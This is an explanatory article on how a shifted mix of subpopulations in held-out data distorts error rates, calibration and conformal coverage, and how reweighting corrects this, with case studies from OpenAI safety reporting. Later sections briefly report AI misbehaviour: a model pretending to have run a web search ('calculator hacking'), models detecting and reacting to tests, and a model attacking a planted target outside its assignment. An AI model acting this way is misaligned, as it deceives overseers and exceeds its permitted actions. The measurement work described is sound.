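# Detecting and correcting a shifted mix of subpopulations in held-out data

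## Held-out data, error rates and coverage

Held-out data are labelled cases that developers exclude from a machine-learning model's training and use afterwards to measure its performance. Developers use them to estimate the error rate, which is the share of cases the model gets wrong. If the model outputs a prediction set, a list of possible labels, they can also estimate coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the true label. People who deploy a model treat both figures as forecasts of how it will perform in use.

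Error rates and coverage measured on held-out data are reliable forecasts only for the same mix of cases. Most populations contain subpopulations that differ in difficulty. A model that reads chest X-rays might do well on sharp images and badly on blurred ones. If blurred images make up half of the held-out data but only a twentieth of a hospital's images, the held-out error rate will overstate the model's error rate at that hospital, even though every label is correct and the model has not changed. Statisticians can often detect such a shifted mix, and can often correct for it by giving some held-out cases more weight than others.

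### What each dataset is for

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes machine learning as resting on a single trick, splitting data into a training set and a test set. Developers fit the model to the training set by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Some of that match can be memorisation, so errors on the training set are a poor guide to errors elsewhere. Errors on the test set are a reliable guide as long as the developers use that set only to measure. Once they start picking models or settings by their test results, those results start to overstate how well the chosen ones perform.

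A calibration set also consists of labelled cases from outside the training set, but developers use it to set a threshold or correct the model's confidence scores. They keep it separate from the test set because a threshold tuned on certain cases will appear to work slightly better on those cases than it does on new ones.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines similar categories. Training data are for fitting a system's "learnable parameters", validation data are for evaluating the system and tuning everything else, and testing data are for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. The article has no separate definition for calibration sets, which are closest to validation data.

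The target population is the set of cases a claim is about, usually the cases the model will be used on in deployment. Often none of these cases has a label. The EU's AI Act addresses the match between data and target population in *Article 10*, which requires data sets for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people concerned.

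Good held-out results are not evidence of such a match. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used samples from university students as its healthy group. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and many other differences unrelated to the disease. It would also have scored almost perfectly on held-out samples from the same collection, but the startup meant the test for a different population of sick and healthy men.

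### The error rate as an average over groups

Suppose a test set of n cases divides into groups, and group k has n_k cases, of which the model gets m_k wrong. The error rate is the total number of errors divided by n. Each group contributes m_k / n to it, which is the same as (n_k / n) × (m_k / n_k), the group's share of the cases times the error rate inside the group. Adding up the groups gives

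overall error = sum over groups of (group share × group error).

This formula holds for any model and any way of dividing the cases, provided every case falls into exactly one group. The list of shares is called the group mix. The formula also holds for the target population, with the population's shares replacing the test set's. Developers use the test-set average as a stand-in for the population average because they cannot collect and label the whole population.

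A model can fail on a small group without raising its overall error rate much. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets with known groups. In one of them, the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, the smallest group has 506 of the 167,093 training images, or 0.3%. In a test set with the same mix, getting every image in that group wrong would add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate. A group is unreliable if the model errs on it more often than it does overall, and the overall error rate alone doesn't show whether such a group exists.

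### Split conformal prediction, step by step

An error rate also doesn't show which individual answers to doubt. Conformal prediction addresses this by returning more labels when the model is less certain. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the method to work by Gammerman, Vovk and others in the late 1990s, and its most widely used form, split conformal prediction, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The method has since spread well beyond statistics. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), for example, applies it to radiotherapy planning.

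The user first chooses α, the tolerated rate of misses. For 90% coverage α is 0.1. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Fit the model on the training set, and choose a score: a number that is large when a candidate label fits an input badly. For a classifier, a common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the label.
2. For each of the n cases in the calibration set, compute the score of its true label.
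3. Take the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) quantile of these n scores as the threshold. In practice this means sorting them from smallest to largest and taking the k-th, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every candidate label and keep each label whose score is at or below the threshold. The labels that remain are the prediction set.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use an image classification example with about 500 calibration images. For 90% coverage, 0.9 × 501 is 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. Suppose this threshold is 0.8, and the model gives a new photograph probabilities of 60% for "fox squirrel", 25% for "marmot", 10% for "mink" and 5% for "beaver". Each label's score is one minus its probability, so the scores are 0.40, 0.75, 0.90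 and 0.95. The prediction set contains fox squirrel and marmot, whose scores are below the threshold.

The factor (1 + 1/n) corrects for the finite size of the calibration set. With 500 cases, it moves the threshold from the 450th score to the 451st, but it matters more with very few cases. A finite threshold for 90% coverage requires at least nine calibration cases, and with exactly nine, the threshold is the largest score. With eight, the threshold would be the ninth score, which does not exist, so by convention it is set to infinity and every prediction set contains every label.

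None of the steps requires a good model. A poor model's scores hardly separate right labels from wrong ones, so the prediction sets are too large to be of much use, but their coverage stays at the level the user set.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed list are also exchangeable, even though removing a case at each draw makes them dependent.

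If the new case and the n calibration cases are exchangeable, and the score was fixed beforehand on separate data, then their n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. The new case has "no special status" among the calibration data, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) puts it. Leaving ties aside, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the score of that label is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score, which means the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1. The probability of that is k / (n + 1). Since k is at least (1 − α)(n + 1), coverage is at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration cases, k is 90 and coverage is exactly 90 out of 100. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1 / (n + 1), and ties can only raise it.

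The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so the guarantee does not depend on the shape of the data or the quality of the model. Training cases cannot also serve as calibration cases, because a model fits its own training data too well. Their scores would be low, and a new case would tend to rank near the top. The rank of a new case can also stop being evenly distributed when the case comes from a population with a different group mix, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

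### What marginal coverage leaves out

Exchangeability guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over everything random in the procedure, including the draw of the calibration set. A user has only one calibration set, and the true coverage given that set is a fixed number a little above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, it typically lies between 88% and 92%. The spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of calibration cases, so halving it takes four times as many.

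The rest of the averaging is over the people or things to be classified, and here a larger calibration set is no help. Marginal coverage breaks up over groups just as the error rate does:

marginal coverage = sum over groups of (group share × coverage within the group).

The theorem guarantees coverage averaged over the whole population, but not within each group. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which group A makes up 90% of the population and group B 10%. The prediction sets always contain the true label for people in A and never for people in B. Marginal coverage is 90%, as promised, but the guarantee is useless to people in B. Coverage that holds within each group is called group-conditional coverage, a stronger property that the basic procedure does not guarantee.

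Milder versions of this are common. The procedure applies one threshold to everybody, so a group whose true labels tend to have high scores will have more of those scores above the threshold. The simple score in the photograph example tends to give hard subgroups less coverage than the target and easy ones more.

### Four kinds of shift

Held-out data and target population can differ in several ways, and the remedy depends on which part of the distribution has stayed the same.

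In a composition shift, the proportions of the groups change, but the distribution of inputs and labels within each group stays the same. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) gives the example of a study of students in one city. Some schools have less money or willingness to take part, so the sample contains too few of their students and too many from other schools. The researchers pick students at random within each school, so the sample is still representative of each school in it. Yang and colleagues define subpopulation shift the same way.

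Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels given an input stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input feature, and the concept goes back to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. In the textbook example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat".

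Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs given a label stays the same. For example, during an outbreak a larger share of a doctor's patients have the disease, but those who have it show the same symptoms as before. Other authors call this prior probability shift or target shift.

Concept shift is a change in the distribution of labels given an input. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so a model that learned the name used in one region will be wrong in another. This is the most troublesome of the four because the inputs may not change at all. If people swapped the labels "cat" and "dog", the pictures would stay the same.

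*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives formulas for the four. Below, x is an input, y is a label, p stands for the held-out data, q stands for the target population, and f_k is the distribution of cases within group k.

| Shift | Held-out data | Target population |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | sum of p_k × f_k(x, y) | sum of q_k × f_k(x, y) |
| Covariate | p(x) × p(y given x) | q(x) × p(y given x) |
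| Label | p(y) × p(x given y) | q(y) × p(x given y) |
| Concept | p(x) × p(y given x) | p(x) × q(y given x) |

The categories overlap. A composition shift is a special case of covariate shift if the group is part of the recorded input, as the school is for Bhattacharyya and Barber, and it is label shift if the groups are the labels. If the groups are hidden, it can look like concept shift. Suppose that half of feverish travellers have malaria and 2% of feverish locals do, and that a clinic does not record who has travelled. If travellers make up half of the clinic's feverish patients, 26% of its feverish patients have malaria, but if travellers make up a tenth, only 6.8% do. To anyone who sees only the fever, the link between fever and malaria seems to have changed, although the rate within each group is the same. When a hidden group affects both inputs and labels, the covariate-shift and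 label-shift assumptions need not hold. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) addresses this problem. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), even covariate shift and label shift can be impossible to distinguish using the data alone, so choosing between them often requires knowledge of how the cases arose.

### Weights

The correction for a composition shift starts from one number per group, the weight:

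weight = share in the target population / share in the held-out data.

If a school has 20% of the city's students but only 10% of the sample, its weight is 2, so each sampled student counts twice. A school with 20% of the students and 40% of the sample has a weight of 0.5. A group with the same share in both has a weight of 1. The weights average 1 across the held-out data because multiplying each group's weight by its held-out share gives its target share, and the target shares sum to 1. A group that is missing from the held-out data has no finite weight, so reweighting can't correct for its absence.

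When there are no distinct groups, the weight of a case is the probability of its input in the target population divided by the probability of that input in the held-out data, or the ratio of densities if the inputs are continuous. This weight is also called the likelihood ratio or density ratio. Bhattacharyya and Barber point out that for a composition shift, one needs to know only the group weights, since the distributions within the groups are the same in the held-out data and the target population. Such weights can correct an error rate, and weighted conformal prediction uses them to set the threshold.

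### The running example

One invented example serves for the calculations from here on. Its cases fall into two groups, routine and hard, with these inputs:

| | Routine | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target population | 90% | 10% |
| Model's error rate | 4% | 30% |
| Score of the true label | exponential, mean 1 | exponential, mean 3 |

The desired coverage is 90%, so α is 0.1. A score with an exponential distribution and mean μ exceeds a value t with probability e^(−t/μ). Such scores start at 0 and have no upper limit, like the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a label. The error rates and the score distributions are separate inputs. Within each group, both are the same in the held-out data and the target population, so any shift in the example is a pure composition shift. The shares of routine and hard cases in the held-out data can vary.

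## How test sets come to hold too many cases that models get wrong

In the running example, hard cases make up 10% of the target population, but in practice their share of the held-out data is often higher. Developers may oversample a difficult group, collect data from whichever sites or users will supply it, or keep particular cases because a model got them wrong. Oversampling and uneven collection mainly change how many cases come from each group, which group weights can correct. Keeping cases that a model got wrong also raises the error rate within each group, and that increase remains after reweighting.

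### Oversampling a known group

Medical researchers routinely oversample patients when a disease is rare. Suppose 0.5% of people in a screening programme have cancer. A random sample of 1,000 would include about five of them, too few to estimate reliably how often a model misses the disease, so researchers build an enriched sample of, say, 500 people with cancer and 500 without. If the model misses 20% of the cancers and raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy people, its error rate is 12.5% on the enriched sample but only about 5.1% in the screening programme.

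This is a label shift. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are the same in both places, so anyone who knows how common the disease is can weight the two rates accordingly to get the overall error rate.

The correction fails if the patients in the enriched sample are not typical of people with the disease. Patients who are easy to recruit are often already in hospital, with advanced disease and obvious symptoms. Physicians call this problem spectrum bias, because the sample covers the wrong part of the spectrum from mild to severe. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described it in 1978, and Mark Lachs and colleagues measured it in 1992 for a dipstick test for urinary tract infections. The test detected 92% of infections among patients whom doctors already thought likely to have one, but only 56% among the others.

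Spectrum bias of this sort makes a test's error rate look too low. Researchers who fill their sample with early, barely visible tumours get an error rate that is too high. In both cases, severity divides the diseased patients into subgroups, and weights can correct the mix of those subgroups if severity was recorded.

### Collecting from some users and not others

A sample can also become unbalanced unintentionally, as when some schools in a city are more willing than others to take part in a study. Datasets of chatbot conversations have the same problem. WildChat, a public dataset, contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their transcripts. These people may not resemble ChatGPT's other users, and their requests are now several years old.

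In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had new models write the next reply in stored conversations, counted how often the replies broke various rules, and compared these rates with the rates after release. Predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and predictions from WildChat by a factor of 2.44. The WildChat predictions were still right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would behave better.

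Even the ChatGPT sample covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts, API use, and every conversation with an attached file. Weighting could correct for underrepresented users, but not for business accounts, because the sample contains none.

### Keeping the cases a model failed

Developers select cases that models get wrong mostly because their older tests have become too easy. One technique is adversarial filtering, which deletes from an ordinary test set the examples that are easy for a chosen model, called the adversary. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a filtering algorithm called AFLite in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. AFLite represents each example by the numbers that the adversary computes internally when processing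 it. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data and deletes each test example that enough of them classify correctly. It repeats these rounds until there is little left to delete. With most adversaries, the first round alone removed more than half of the test examples.

In another technique, people write new questions, see at once whether a model answers them correctly, and earn a reward if it doesn't.

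In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used a variant of this method for questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph are not steaming. They kept a "seed" question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote slightly altered versions of each seed and kept those that at least one of seven models got wrong. Four people also attempted each seed, and the researchers dropped it if fewer than three succeeded. After an audit for ambiguity and wrong answers, 136 families of four questions remained (544 in all).

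The seed filter gives the five models 20 tries between them. If each model fails a question 5% of the time, independently on every try, the question has a 64% chance of passing the filter. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance is 18%, and a question that no model ever fails cannot pass.

Users can also select the cases that enter a test set. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the safety report released with that model, one test of factual accuracy consists of conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. Another set, called challenging prompts, comes from real conversations in which OpenAI's existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses".

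### Why weights do not undo selection on failure

Let e be a model's error rate among cases with certain inputs. Suppose that such a case enters the test set with probability a if the model fails on it, and with probability b if the model gets it right. The error rate among the selected cases is then

e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b).

If selection depends only on the inputs, failures and successes with the same inputs are equally likely to enter the test set, so the error rate among them doesn't change. The result is a covariate shift, or a composition shift if the inputs identify the group. If failures are more likely to enter than successes with the same inputs, the error rate among those cases rises. The model then looks worse at everything to someone who sees only the test set.

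The running example can show the size of the effect if we no longer assume that each group's error rate is the same in the held-out data as in the population. A developer takes 10,000 cases from the population and keeps every case the model fails, plus a random quarter of the rest.

| | Routine | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the population | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures among them | 360 (4%) | 300 (30%) | 660 (6.6%) |
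| Cases in the test set | 2,520 | 475 | 2,995 |
| Failures among them | 360 (14.3%) | 300 (63.2%) | 660 (22.0%) |

The error rate on the test set is more than three times the true one. Part of the increase comes from the group mix, since hard cases now make up 15.9% of the total instead of 10%. Weighting the groups back to 90% and 10% gives 0.9 × 14.3% + 0.1 × 63.2%, or 19.2%. This removes less than a fifth of the excess. The rest comes from inflated error rates within the groups, which reweighting doesn't change.

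The developer could correct the estimate by using the selection probabilities. Each success in the test set represents four in the population, so counting each one four times gives 9,340 successes and 660 failures, and the error rate is 6.6% again. This works whenever the probabilities are known and none of them is zero. If the developer had kept only failures, the error rate on the test set would be 100% for any model, and weighting could not correct it because there would be no successes to weight.

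Weights can't correct for the selection of failures even when the full text of a question determines whether a model fails on it, so that selecting failures is also a way of selecting inputs. The weights would have to distinguish individual questions, but in practice they distinguish only topics or types of user. The test set would also contain none of the questions that the model always gets right, so it would lack the overlap that weighting requires.

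### When the tested model is a different one

Developers usually collect the cases that an older model, A, got wrong and then test a newer model, B, on them. Suppose that both models have the running example's error rates and that, within each group, B's failures are independent of A's. On the 660 cases that A failed, A's error rate is 100%, while B's is 15.8% because 300 of the cases are hard. B looks far better than A, although the two are equally good.

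For B, however, selecting A's failures has changed only the group mix. B still fails 4% of the routine cases and 30% of the hard ones, so weighting by group brings its overall failure rate from 15.8% back to 6.6%. The bias that remains after weighting therefore depends on how much the two models' failures overlap within each group.

The *Humanity's First Exam* results suggest that different models often fail on the same questions. In families of questions where at least three of the 18 models failed, Kelly and colleagues found that a single question accounted for an average of 61% of the failed attempts. The figure would have been 43% if each model's failures had fallen on random questions in the family. The four questions in a family are near copies, so even a very fine division into groups would leave some correlation between models' failures.

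Phang and colleagues tested whether filtering is fair to all models. They filtered four English-language test sets, using each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary. On one of these sets, MNLI, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Scores fell most for models that started from the same pretrained network as the adversary.

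The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. This may be partly noise, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places. On the two harder test sets, which ask about everyday situations, the stronger models still tended to score higher. Phang and colleagues found similar but weaker signs in two datasets that people had written to fool a model, and did not conclude that such tests are useless. The models they tested are from 2021 or earlier, but the mechanism does not depend on how strong the models are.

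They also found that the filter kept too many examples on which human annotators disagreed. This is expected, because a wrong or doubtful label can make a good answer look like a failure. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong and that a model errs on 4% of all cases, whatever their labels. It will have 396 failures on correctly labeled cases and about 100 on mislabeled ones. About a fifth of its failures therefore have wrong labels, compared with 1% of the whole set.

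Both newer tests show signs of this. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the 251 families that had passed the human check. The reasons were ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, problems with the automatic grader, or variants that changed the task. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low score on hateful content (0.868) to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

### OpenAI's challenging and representative prompts

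OpenAI also tests its models on ordinary conversations, so its reports allow a rare comparison between a test set of failures and a more representative one. On the challenging prompts about harassment, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822, meaning 17.8% of its replies broke the policy. On conversations broadly representative of recent ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would break it. The first rate is more than 300 times the second.

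Selecting hard prompts explains only part of the 300-fold gap between the two failure rates. The challenging prompts in this test are all about harassment, whereas the 0.056% is a share of all turns, and most ChatGPT users are asking about something else. If 0.5% of turns gave the model an occasion for harassment, it would be failing on 11% of those, not far below 17.8%. If 5% did, it would be failing on about 1%. OpenAI has not published that share, so we cannot tell from the two figures how much harder the challenging prompts are than ordinary prompts on the same subject. We can tell that 17.8% is no guide to how often users meet the problem. OpenAI likewise writes in the report that error rates on these prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

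The estimate of 0.056% is itself uncertain. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the equivalent of 56 for GPT-5.5 in April. Most of this apparent drop must come from changes to the measurement, because when OpenAI put both models through the same simulation, it found significant changes only in sexual content and in replies about mental health. OpenAI says that its April estimates are not comparable with the later figures. It also merged the challenging prompts for harassment with those for hate, so there is no later figure comparable to the 0.822 either. GPT-5.5 scores 1.000 on the merged test.

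Williams and colleagues provide a better comparison because they list both measures for four earlier models. The challenging-prompt columns below give the share of replies that broke the policy, and the other columns give violations per 100,000 turns in actual use.

| Model | Harassment, challenging prompts | Harassment, actual use | Extremism, challenging prompts | Extremism, actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
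| GPT-5 | 24.1% | 32.0 | 0% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.4% | 70.4 | 0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.0% | 56.0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | 63.4 | 0% | 4.6 |

GPT-5 had the second-highest failure rate on the challenging harassment prompts but the lowest failure rate in actual use. On extremism, no model failed any of the challenging prompts, while the failure rate in use rose, fell and rose again from one model to the next. Some of this will reflect changes in what people asked for, since people used each model during a different period. But a developer who relied on the challenging prompts would have expected less harassment from GPT-5.2 than from GPT-5, when the rate in use was actually higher for GPT-5.2.

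OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the warning about challenging prompts and extends it to other tests. Its tests for users under 18 combine deliberate oversampling with selection for difficulty, because they cover one age group and use some of the hardest examples from real traffic. OpenAI says that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in typical use. For conversations that users flagged as wrong, OpenAI now reports both how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the error that the user flagged. The second figure is useful because it isolates the failure that put the conversation into the test.

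### Forecasting from ordinary conversations

Williams and colleagues use an alternative they call deployment simulation. They draw a random sample of conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automatic grader then labels the replies, and the share with a given problem is the forecast rate for that problem. The sample isn't selected for failures, so the forecast needs no correction for such selection. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

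They tested whether the simulation and the challenging prompts would each have predicted if the rate of disallowed content in use rose or fell from one model to the next. The test covered nine kinds of disallowed content and three model changes, for 27 cases. In 13 of these, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts in seven.

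This is good evidence about large changes, though three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were ties on extremism, where the test was too easy to show any change. The evidence is weaker for small changes. Over all 27 cases, the other method was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times, but in the 14 cases where little had changed, the counts were eight and nine, not much better than chance.

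For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. They expected their simulation to be more accurate than a simple baseline, which assumes that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The results did not support this. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). A few large misses worsened its average. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The baseline forecast was 11.0.

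A second hypothesis was that the simulation would estimate rates more accurately than the challenging prompts would. For each category, the researchers fitted a line relating the three earlier models' scores on the challenging prompts to their rates in use. This method uses a selected test set without requiring the selection probabilities, but three points are a poor basis for a line. For non-violent wrongdoing, it predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 turns, when the true rate was 11.4. For harassment, it predicted 47.6, which was closer to the true rate of 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

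They then separated two possible sources of error in the forecasts. One is a shift in the mix of cases, which happens when people send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one. The other is a simulation that does not reproduce real conditions, such as the results of a web search. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment as well as from GPT-5.2's. A gap between these two simulated rates can only come from the different conversations. If GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations differs from its real rate, the only possible cause is an imperfect simulation.

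Imperfect simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the biggest miss would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Better engineering seems to help. In July, OpenAI reported that its simulation of GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations was off by a median factor of only 1.2. The shift in messages had a small effect, but this was found for one chatbot over a few months. A new feature or a new kind of customer could change the mix much more, and Williams and colleagues caution against taking their results as evidence of robustness to such a sudden change.

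Ordinary conversations also look less like tests. A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, and weights can't correct for that change. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test, it classified at least 98.9% of those from six groups of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from the simulation.

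### The case for hard test sets

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. At GPT-5.4's rate of 63.4 per 100,000, a developer would have to read nearly 10,000 ordinary turns to find six cases of harassment. With the challenging prompts, about 30 would be enough. When failures are rarer still, even a large random sample will probably miss them. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing one.

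Hard cases also separate models that look alike on easy ones. OpenAI introduced its challenging prompts because models had come close to full marks on its earlier tests. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra answers 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and Claude Opus 5.5 answers 91.2%. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, and those scores are 92.4% and 63.0%. Neither pair of figures measures how often these models fail on simple questions in general, because questions that the original panel found easy were left out. But they show that one model is much more consistent than the other on questions of this kind. The researchers had finished collecting questions before 16 of the 18 models came out, so the test was not built around those models' failures.

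Researchers sometimes choose cases likely to produce a failure because they want to study that failure. To see whether its models would attack computers outside their assignment, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking test and planted a tempting target in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a simulation of 54,218 ordinary coding tasks inside the company, an automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 0.063% of GPT-6 Astra's. These rates are not directly comparable with the attack rates because the monitor looked for many kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation gives a better idea of how often something goes wrong in daily work, but OpenAI could not have learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's 73 flags how the model behaves when it meets an impossible task and an unguarded target.

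A developer can collect many likely failures and still estimate the overall failure rate by oversampling with known probabilities. Williams and colleagues propose this for rare misbehaviour, though they haven't tried it. Suppose a quick filter marks 1% of conversations as risky. The developer could test all of these and a random 1% of the others, which comes to about 2% of the total. About half of the test set would then be risky conversations. Because every conversation had a known chance of at least 1 in 100 of being included, the developer could still estimate the overall rate by weighting each one by the inverse of its chance.

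## How a changed mix distorts error rates, confidence and coverage

The effect of a changed mix on the overall error rate can be calculated from each group's error rate and its share of the cases. In the running example, the error rate is 6.6% in the target population, where a tenth of the cases are hard. On a test set that is half routine and half hard, it is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 30%, or 17%. The difference of 10.4 percentage points equals the change in the share of hard cases (40 points) times the gap between the two groups' error rates (26 points).

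If the model erred equally often on both groups, the mix would not affect the overall error rate. A larger test set doesn't help, because 100,000 cases at the same 50/50 mix would give the developer a very precise estimate of the wrong error rate.

### When the mix reverses a ranking

The mix can also affect which of two models looks better. Suppose a second model errs on only 2% of routine cases but 40% of hard ones.

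| | Routine | Hard | Test set (50/50) | Target population (90/10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4% | 30% | 17% | 6.6% |
| Rival model | 2% | 40% | 21% | 5.8% |

A developer who chooses by test-set error rate will pick the original model, which makes about 14% more errors in deployment than the rival would. The rival has the lower error rate when hard cases make up less than one sixth of the total, and the original does when they make up more. The ranking can reverse only if each model beats the other on some group, because a model that is better on every group has the lower error rate at every mix. The original might still be the right choice if errors on hard cases are more serious, but its lower error rate on the test set is not a reason to choose it.

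Reversals like this happen with real language models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts the questions of 54 benchmarks by subject and other attributes, and compares 15 models on a selection of them. Of the 105 pairs of models, 29.5% change order between science questions and questions about art and sports. Some of these reversals are probably noise between nearly tied models. The researchers also drew 1,000-question test sets using four sampling schemes, two of which copied the subject mix of a well-known benchmark. On average, a model's accuracy differed between its best and worst schemes by 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 points in Korean. The top two models on a test set balanced across subjects swapped places on a set of questions suited to a legal chatbot.

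### Stated confidence

Many models attach a confidence to each answer. A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is also measured as an average over groups. Suppose the model gives answers at 80% confidence equally often in both groups, and 84% of these answers are right on routine cases but only 44% on hard ones. At the 90/10 mix, 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 44% = 80% of them are right, so the model looks well calibrated at this level. At 50/50, only 64% are right. At either mix, the stated confidence is slightly too low for routine cases and far too high for hard ones.

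Recalibrating on the 50/50 data would instead make the model underconfident in deployment. It would assign 64% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, and users would spend time checking answers they could have relied on.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large test of whether models stay calibrated when the data shift. They calibrated some of their models by temperature scaling, which uses validation data to fit a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. They then distorted the test images in 80 ways, such as blurring, and measured expected calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged over bins of answers with similar confidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, temperature scaling cut the median error across the distortions from 0.127 to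 0.049, but the error was still about 0.18 or more for a quarter of them. On advert-click data with some of the inputs scrambled, it raised the median from 0.097 to 0.113. These covariate shifts produce new kinds of input, so the results are only indirect evidence about changes in the mix of existing groups.

By contrast, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that more recent image models tend to be underconfident on ordinary images and become better calibrated, or slightly overconfident, on difficult ones. This fits the arithmetic above. A shift towards hard cases lowers accuracy at a given confidence, which worsens the calibration of an overconfident model but can improve that of an underconfident one.

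Difficulty has a similar effect on language models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions. One set, LifeEval, gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and estimates the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

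Whether these models are overconfident therefore depends on the mix. On a test with equal numbers of one-year and 20-year questions, they would be overconfident by about 7 percentage points. With nine 20-year questions for every one-year question, they would be underconfident by about 8 points. Across all six sets, Michael and colleagues found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, but this nine-point gap also reflects their choice of questions. Difficulty had a much weaker effect on overconfidence in the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On LifeEval, a 10-point increase in difficulty raised overconfidence by about 1.7 points in these models and by 7.3 points in the others.

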